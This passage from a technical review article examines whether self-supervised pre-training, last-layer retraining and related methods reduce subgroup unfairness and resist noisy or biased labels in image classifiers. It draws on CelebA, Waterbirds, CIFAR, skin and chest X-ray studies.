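*FairAdaBN* tests the idea more directly by training networks on the Fitzpatrick17k skin images with separate normalisation for light and dark skin, so that neither group's averages could dominate the other's. The equalized-odds gap fell from 10.54 to 9.91 points, a drop smaller than the original network's standard deviation across three runs (0.98). Adding a penalty for unequal predictions reduced the gap to 7.73 points, but accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.7%, and the gap then varied widely between runs.

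A simpler explanation for the CelebA result is that SimCLR trains on cropped, blurred and colour-altered copies of images, so its stored averages describe those copies. A frozen encoder would then normalise ordinary photographs with the wrong averages, which would reduce accuracy for every subgroup. Ramapuram and colleagues did not test this. Either way, developers who freeze an encoder with batch normalisation have good reason to update its averages on their own images. This took 4.4 times less time than training the full network, and updating the averages requires no labels.

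### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer sets how much weight each feature gets, so it can cause unfairness even when the encoder's features are good. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the last layer and trained the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

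In one test, the networks had to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 1%. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. A leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group reached 88.9%, but it requires a group label for every training image.

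Another test, on the Waterbirds dataset, suggests why this works. The dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A network trained on it had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

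In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining the last layer clearly helped only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. They varied the ratio of small to large groups between 0.05 and 1, separately for each dataset. Some researchers had earlier reported gains from retraining on unbalanced data, but those gains came mostly from hidden balancing, for example by giving more weight to images that the original network got wrong. Most of the improvement therefore came from balancing the data, as it did when Wang and Russakovsky changed their fine-tuning sets.

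Fine-tuning the encoder before retraining the last layer can still help. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders with and without fine-tuning on the task's own training set, retraining the last layer on balanced data in every case. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 92.9%. On CelebA, the best encoder without fine-tuning reached 88.3%, and the best with it reached 92.2%. Fine-tuning improved every encoder tested on CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays.

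Fine-tuning on CelebA hair colour also made gender harder to read from the features of many networks. This is surprising because 94% of the people labelled blond are women, so gender helps predict hair colour. By contrast, in the earlier face-outlining experiment, women's and men's features moved apart during fine-tuning as the women's labels got worse. Fine-tuning can evidently push groups' features together or apart, depending on the task and its labels.

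Izmailov and colleagues also compared kinds of pre-training, using a ResNet-50 and the same ImageNet pictures for each. Supervised pre-training gave the best worst-group results, but three self-supervised methods did nearly as well. As with Ramapuram and colleagues' networks, pre-training without labels gave no clear advantage. But Izmailov and colleagues were studying spurious correlations and treated the labels as correct, so their experiment can't show whether self-supervised pre-training helps when annotators are biased.

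Results on skin images show that retraining the last layer cannot fix everything. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) used a dataset in which coloured patches appear on the skin in nearly half the images of benign lesions and in none of the images of malignant ones. They therefore had to paste patches into images of malignant lesions to test that combination.

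| Lesion | Accuracy, original network | Accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that the worst group improved from 64.4% to 85.8%, where "worst" means worst before retraining. After retraining, benign lesions without a patch did worst, so worst-group performance rose only to 77.7%. False alarms in that group nearly quadrupled. This may be worthwhile in cancer screening, since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm.

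They also looked at which parts of an image activated individual features, and found that some responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can give such a feature more or less weight, but it can't separate the lesion from the patch. The 98.6% for malignant lesions with patches may also be too high, because the new layer could have learned to recognise pasted patches.

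### When labels in the balanced set are wrong

Retraining on balanced groups requires two labels for each image, one for the category and one for the group, and either can be wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) found in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* that when as few as 5% of group labels were wrong, methods that relied on them did worse than a method that used no group labels in training.

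Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues studied wrong category labels in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). They took networks trained on correct labels, randomly flipped a share of the labels in the retraining set, and retrained the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA.

| How the method balances the groups | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
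|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses correct group labels | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| Guesses small groups from mistakes (SELF) | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Guesses small groups from mistakes (RAD) | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| RAD, after correcting labels by neighbours' vote | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |

SELF and RAD give priority to images whose labels differ from a biased classifier's predictions. When the labels are correct, many of these images show people from small groups, such as blond men. When labels are wrong, they also include many mislabelled images from the large groups, which crowd out the images of blond men. The last method avoids most of this damage by first giving each image the majority label of the images with the most similar features.

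A vote among an image's nearest neighbours corrects random labelling mistakes well, because most of the neighbours still have the right label. Annotation bias is harder to correct this way. If annotators labelled most blond men "not blond", a blond man's nearest neighbours would often be other mislabelled blond men, and the vote would give the same wrong label. The experiment did not test such cases.

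### Taking gender out of the features

Developers can also try to remove a characteristic such as gender from the encoder's features. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* describes a way to do this during self-supervised training. Like SimCLR, the method trains the network to give altered copies of an image similar features. It must also stop the network from giving every image the same features. Some methods do this by spreading the features of all images, taken together, evenly over a sphere. But women's features could still fill one half of the sphere and men's the other.

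The new method, Unbiased Open World, also makes each group's features spread evenly over the whole sphere. In simplified notation, its loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{copies}} + \lambda\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{each group}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{all images}}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the spread matters compared with matching copies, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that concerns all images together. If each group's features followed exactly the same distribution, nobody could tell a person's group from them. In practice some information remains. In a test with handwritten digits on two background colours, a classifier could identify the colour from the features 100% of the time without the group term and 74% with it, where guessing would give 50%.

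The method needs no task labels, but it needs a group label for every training image. It reduces bias by adding human annotation to pre-training, whereas the usual argument for self-supervised learning is that removing annotation reduces bias.

The researchers started from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet and trained it further on CelebA or Waterbirds. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. They trained the supervised network in the table directly on the task labels. Each cell gives accuracy, then the equalized-odds gap between women and men for CelebA, or between land and water backgrounds for Waterbirds.

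| Labels used in the further training | "Attractive" | "Big nose" | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task labels (supervised) | 82.4%, gap 21.4% | 84.4%, gap 24.6% | 83.8%, gap 33.8% |
| None (even spread over all images) | 80.1%, gap 31.4% | 82.2%, gap 27.0% | 73.4%, gap 52.6% |
| Group labels (Unbiased Open World) | 75.7%, gap 6.5% | 81.5%, gap 3.6% | 78.3%, gap 8.1% |

Unbiased Open World greatly reduced the subgroup gap in all three tasks. Compared with label-free training, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on "Attractive" and by less than a point on "Big nose", and it rose on Waterbirds.

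In the second row, training without any labels and then freezing the encoder gave a larger gap than supervised training in every task. The comparison isn't perfect, since the supervised network could adapt fully to the task and the ImageNet starting point had probably used labels. Still, this row matters more to the case for removing labels, because this combination should have had the smallest gaps if labels were their main source.

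When the researchers removed gender using only gender labels, the gap between young and older people in the "Attractive" task fell only slightly, from 20.1% to 17.9%. When they used labels for all four combinations of gender and age, the age gap fell to 11.5%, but the gender gap was 13.3% instead of 6.4%. A team therefore has to decide in advance which groups to protect, and needs enough images of every combination.

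"Attractive" is a subjective label, so a small gap in this task is hard to interpret. A classifier that copied the annotators' prejudices exactly would have a gap of zero.

Removing all information about gender from the features would not guarantee equalized odds either. Suppose annotators call 60% of women and 30% of men attractive. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if, in both groups, it calls attractive 80% of the people with that label and 20% of those without it. It would then call 56% of the women and 38% of the men attractive. If the features contained no information about gender, the classifier would have to call the same share of both groups attractive, so its error rates could not match across the groups unless it did no better than guessing. The small gaps in the table are therefore an experimental result that the method's theory does not guarantee.

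### When to stop pre-training

The length of pre-training can matter as much as the choice of method. In the CelebA run described earlier, the equalized-odds gap between women and men rose from 3.2% to 31.7%. That run used Unbiased Open World on a network with random starting weights, so it was only partly label-free. No "Attractive" label influenced the encoder, but gender labels did throughout.

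The figures are averages over four runs, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the rise. The rise is striking because the loss was supposed to keep gender out of the features. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* suggests a possible reason but does not test it. The loss acts on the output of a small network that developers place after the encoder and discard when pre-training ends. This network could learn to filter out gender while the encoder keeps it.

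SimCLR also discards a small network of this kind, but the experiment did not track the gap during ordinary label-free training, where the results might differ. To choose the fairest encoder, a developer has to test several versions on images labeled for both gender and the task.

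## Whether self-supervised pre-training protects against biased labels

A developer who chooses an encoder by its performance gaps between subgroups has to trust the test set's labels, as most fairness studies do. Yfantidou and colleagues, for example, define fairness as "performing equally on different demographic breakdowns". A classifier can appear to meet this definition by repeating its annotators' mistakes. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that papers on fairness often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

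### How biased test labels reward the wrong classifier

In the earlier example, the annotators missed the mildest 30% of the 250 sick people in group B, so 75 of the 325 people labelled "healthy" in that group were sick. Suppose the test set has the same numbers and mistakes. One classifier copies the annotators' labels exactly, and another finds every sick person with no false alarms.

| Classifier | Group | Sick people really detected | True positive rate on the faulty labels | False positive rate on the faulty labels | Accuracy on the faulty labels |
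|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the annotators | A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Copies the annotators | B | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 85% |

When measured against these labels, the classifier that copies them satisfies equalized odds, although it misses 75 sick people in group B. The classifier that diagnoses everyone correctly does not, because those 75 people count as false positives among the 325 people in B labeled healthy.

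Partial improvements also look harmful. If label-free pre-training helped the copying classifier find 40 of the 75 mild cases, it would detect 86% of B's sick people instead of 70%. Its measured false positive rate in B would rise from 0% to 12%, and a researcher would conclude that the new encoder made the classifier less fair.

Faulty labels can also make a gap look more certain than it is. *False Confidence* (2026) scored a network's outlines of the cervical spine in 76 images against both experts' outlines and automated ones. The difference between three age groups was not significant when the scores were based on the experts' outlines (p = 0.27), but it was when they were based on the automated ones (p = 0.026). The automated outlines closely resembled the network's own, so the scores varied little and even a small difference between age groups was significant. Scores were worst for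 patients over 60 in both comparisons, which *False Confidence* attributes to degeneration of the spine making the images harder to outline.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) calls this kind of problem the "Biased Ruler" effect and finds it in breast MRI scans, where automated labels were worse for younger patients. Networks trained on those labels learned and amplified the bias.

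### Training on labels that are wrong at random

Researchers can avoid a biased test set by taking a dataset whose labels they trust, corrupting only the training labels, and testing on the correct ones. Most such experiments with self-supervised pre-training use random errors, known as label noise.

In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) replaced a share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels with labels drawn at random from all ten categories. They then fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks on this data, one pre-trained with labels on a shrunken version of ImageNet and the other pre-trained without labels on CIFAR-10's own images, using SimCLR. For comparison, they cited another team's results for a smaller network without pre-training.

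| Labels replaced at random | No pre-training | ImageNet with labels | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 92.4% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| 90% | 42.7% | 62.7% | 82.9% |

An accuracy of 82.9% is possible with 90% of the labels replaced because the correct label is still the most common one in each category. The replacements are drawn at random and sometimes match the correct label, so about 19% of the pictures in each category are labeled correctly, while each wrong label appears on only 9%.

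SimCLR's advantage over supervised pre-training was small until most of the labels were wrong. It disappeared when Ghosh and Lan used 1,000 correctly labelled pictures to teach the network how much weight to give each training example. With 90% of the other labels replaced, accuracy was 90.9% after supervised pre-training and 90.2% after SimCLR. A team that can check a thousand labels may therefore gain little from switching to SimCLR.

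Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, found the same pattern with a smaller network. Supervised ImageNet pre-training was slightly ahead when at most 20% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong, but with 80% wrong, it reached 33.7% while SimCLR reached 57.2%.

In both studies, SimCLR was also pre-trained on the task's own images, while the supervised encoder was not. Another experiment by Szczecina and colleagues suggests that this matters. They classified satellite images with a downloaded DINOv2 encoder and with one they had pre-trained by the same method on the satellite images. After full fine-tuning with 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 3.8 points with the downloaded encoder and by 2.0 points with the other. Neither encoder's pre-training used labels, so the lack of labels cannot explain the difference.

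Chest X-rays provide the clearest counterexample to the idea that any self-supervised encoder will resist wrong labels. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) took three encoders pre-trained on everyday pictures and fine-tuned them on 15,000 X-rays labelled by radiologists. With the original labels, DINOv3 had an AUC of 90.3 out of 100 and a supervised ImageNet encoder had 86.4. After the team corrupted 40% of the labels, DINOv3 fell 12.4 points to 77.9, while the supervised encoder fell 5.7 points to 80.7. DINOv2, the third encoder, lost 8.7 points. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, DINOv3 lost 33.9 points and the supervised encoder lost 1.2. These results come from one collection of X-rays, and DINOv3 did not decline steadily. Most of its early loss came at 10% noise, and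 it lost almost nothing more between 10% and 20%.

Wrong labels can also enter pre-training. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) compared SimCLR with a version that pairs images by their labels, and concluded that noisy labels do little to improve contrastive learning. A developer who doubts the labels would therefore lose little by leaving them out of pre-training.

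### Why contrastive features resist random errors

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, offer a mathematical explanation. Contrastive training gives similar features to pictures of the same kind. Xue and colleagues call each distinguishable kind a sub-class; apples and oranges, for instance, could be sub-classes of fruit. The features then vary strongly along a few directions, one for each sub-class, and only weakly along all the others.

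Suppose a linear layer learns from these features, with a penalty $\beta$ on large weights. It follows from Xue and colleagues' solution that, along a direction of strength $s$, the layer reproduces this share of the pattern in the labels:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the share is 91% for a direction of strength 1 and 9% for one of strength 0.1. The correct categories line up with the strong directions, so the layer learns them almost completely. Random labelling mistakes are scattered over pictures that look alike, so the layer could memorise those mistakes only by using the weak directions. It therefore gives all the apples nearly the same score and predicts the majority label for them.

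When fine-tuning can change every layer, the protection is temporary. Xue and colleagues found that a network pre-trained with SimCLR took much longer to memorise wrong labels than one with random starting weights, but it did begin to do so. Even so, with 80% of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted at random, SimCLR pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.0% accuracy. This was higher than any of the 11 noisy-label methods in their comparison achieved without SimCLR pre-training.

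Their proof also sets a limit on the share of wrong labels, $\alpha$, that a linear layer is guaranteed to overcome. If the features separate the sub-classes perfectly, the limit is

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}}\, c_{\max}},$$

where $n_{\max}$ and $n_{\min}$ are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-class. The remaining term, $c_{\max}$, is the largest share of any sub-class's wrong labels that go to a single wrong category. For ten categories of equal size and mistakes spread evenly over the other nine, $c_{\max}$ is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the mistakes in a sub-class go to one category, the limit drops to 50%.

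A diagnosis with only two answers, "sick" and "healthy", always has the lower limit, because there is only one possible wrong answer. Small groups lower the limit further. If the smallest sub-class is a tenth the size of the largest, the guarantee covers only about 9% of wrong labels. A network may do better than the guarantee, but results from ten evenly sized categories are weak evidence about a rare group of patients.

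### When errors depend on the group or the image

*GFLC* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of label error by what they depend on. The table illustrates them with annotators who label people as sick or healthy.

| Kind of error | What the chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Annotators mislabel 30% of everyone |
| Category-dependent | The true category | They miss 30% of sick people but never mislabel healthy ones |
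| Group-dependent | The person's group | They miss 30% of sick people in B and none in A |
| Image-dependent | What the image shows | They miss every mild case |

When annotation bias takes the form of wrong labels, the errors depend on the group and often on the image too, as when annotators miss only B's mild cases. This matters a lot for Xue and colleagues' argument. If annotators miss a random 30% of B's sick people, most labels are still correct for each kind of sick person. But if they miss all 75 mild cases, and the features show both severity and group, those 75 people form a sub-class in which every label is wrong. The mistakes then line up with a strong direction in the features, and the linear layer learns them as easily as it learns correct labels. Better features could therefore make the annotators' bias easier to learn.

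The benefit seems to shrink as errors become less random. Ghosh and Lan tried category-dependent errors, such as labelling trucks as cars and swapping cats with dogs. At an error rate of 40%, supervised ImageNet pre-training reached 90.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SimCLR reached 88.4%, both about six points lower than with correct labels. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR was ahead by 54.3% to 52.4%. They suggest that the supervised encoder did well because many of its ImageNet categories overlap with the CIFAR ones. On CIFAR-10 with this type of error, seven of the 11 special methods in Xue and colleagues' comparison beat SimCLR with ordinary fine-tuning.

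Medical images are similar in this respect. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, tested eight self-supervised methods on five medical collections and found contrastive learning the most effective. But the classifiers resisted category-dependent label errors less well than random ones. Their example is a radiologist who might mistake pneumonia for COVID-19 but would be less likely to call it normal.

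Human labelling mistakes are a harder test. Szczecina and colleagues used versions of CIFAR labelled by people, with about 40% of the labels wrong. The table compares SimCLR with training from scratch.

| Dataset | Training labels | From scratch | SimCLR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 83.3% | 88.6% | 5.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% wrong at random | 73.0% | 82.8% | 9.8 points |
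| CIFAR-10 | About 40% wrong, human mistakes | 72.7% | 78.7% | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Correct | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% wrong at random | 41.4% | 50.4% | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | About 40% wrong, human mistakes | 43.9% | 47.6% | 3.7 points |

Szczecina and colleagues conclude that the benefits of pre-training extend to human labeling mistakes, and SimCLR helped in every comparison. However, it helped only about half a point more with human mistakes than with correct labels, while with random mistakes it helped four to six points more. Most of its benefit with human labels therefore seems to come from better features in general rather than resistance to the mistakes. Pre-training in the human-label tests lasted 50 passes through the data instead of 100, but the gains had already begun to level off by then.

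The evidence from Clothing1M, a collection of about a million shopping photographs, is more favourable. Software took the labels from the surrounding text, and nearly 40% are wrong. Ghosh and Lan reached 73.3% accuracy with SimCLR, against 68.9% for a supervised ImageNet encoder in another team's paper. Szczecina and colleagues also found that SimCLR did better. But in both cases SimCLR had learned from the clothing photographs, and only two of the 14 kinds of clothing appear in ImageNet, so its advantage may come from more relevant training images. Neither CIFAR nor Clothing1M can show whether errors differ between groups of people, since the task is to label objects.

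Self-supervised pre-training might also help a team find and correct wrong labels. Szczecina and colleagues used a method that flags a label when the trained network predicts a different one with high confidence. When 40% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong at random, pre-training with SimCLR raised the F1 score for finding them from 0.85 to 0.90. The method may miss biased labels, because if a network has learned to classify B's mild cases as healthy, its predictions match the labels on those cases.

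Such checks are even harder on medical images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimated how strongly each training example affected a network. On handwritten digits, the method found over 90% of the deliberately mislabelled examples, with less than 1% false positives. On CheXpert X-rays, the estimates for correctly and incorrectly labelled examples overlapped much more.

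### The experiments that come closest

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have directly tested whether self-supervised pre-training protects against biased labels. To do so, researchers would have to compare it with supervised pre-training, give one group worse training labels than another, and test on labels that do not share the bias.

The best-matched comparison of pre-training methods is in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, by Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026). They trained encoders on up to 180,300 chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection in three ways: with contrastive learning without labels, with labels for 13 findings, and with radiologists' reports. They then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier for each finding, and used the same cut-off for every patient. They tested nine public encoders the same way.

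At each of two hospitals, none of the 117 classifiers built on the public encoders had an AUC that differed significantly between racial groups. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the 117 at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, with a median of 6. The team's own encoders showed the same pattern regardless of training method, and so did an encoder with random weights.

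An untrained encoder cannot have learned bias from labels, so labels in pre-training are unlikely to be the main cause of these gaps. However, the contrast between methods is weaker than it looks because all the team's pre-trained encoders started from DINOv3, so even those that learned from labels had first been trained with self-supervision.

Lotfinia and colleagues scored the classifiers on the collections' own labels, which software had extracted from reports. Some of the apparent false alarms could therefore be real disease that the labels left out, like the 75 mild cases in group B. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that hospitals examine the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, but adjusting a cut-off to fit biased labels could do harm. Raising group B's cut-off until the 75 "false alarms" disappeared would make the faultless classifier miss the same people the annotators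 missed.

Jones et al. and Stanley et al. both mislabelled sick patients or dense tissue in one group at a time and tested on the original labels, but neither compared ways of pre-training. Their set-ups would be easy to extend. A team could pre-train two encoders on the same mammograms, one with density labels and one with SimCLR, which uses no labels. They would fine-tune both on labels that miss the least obvious dense cases from one make of scanner, and experts would relabel the test images. Comparing the results with a second run, with the same number of errors scattered at random, would show how much of SimCLR's known protection against random errors carries over to biased labels. If the reasoning about sub-classes is right, SimCLR should help much less in the first run than in the second.
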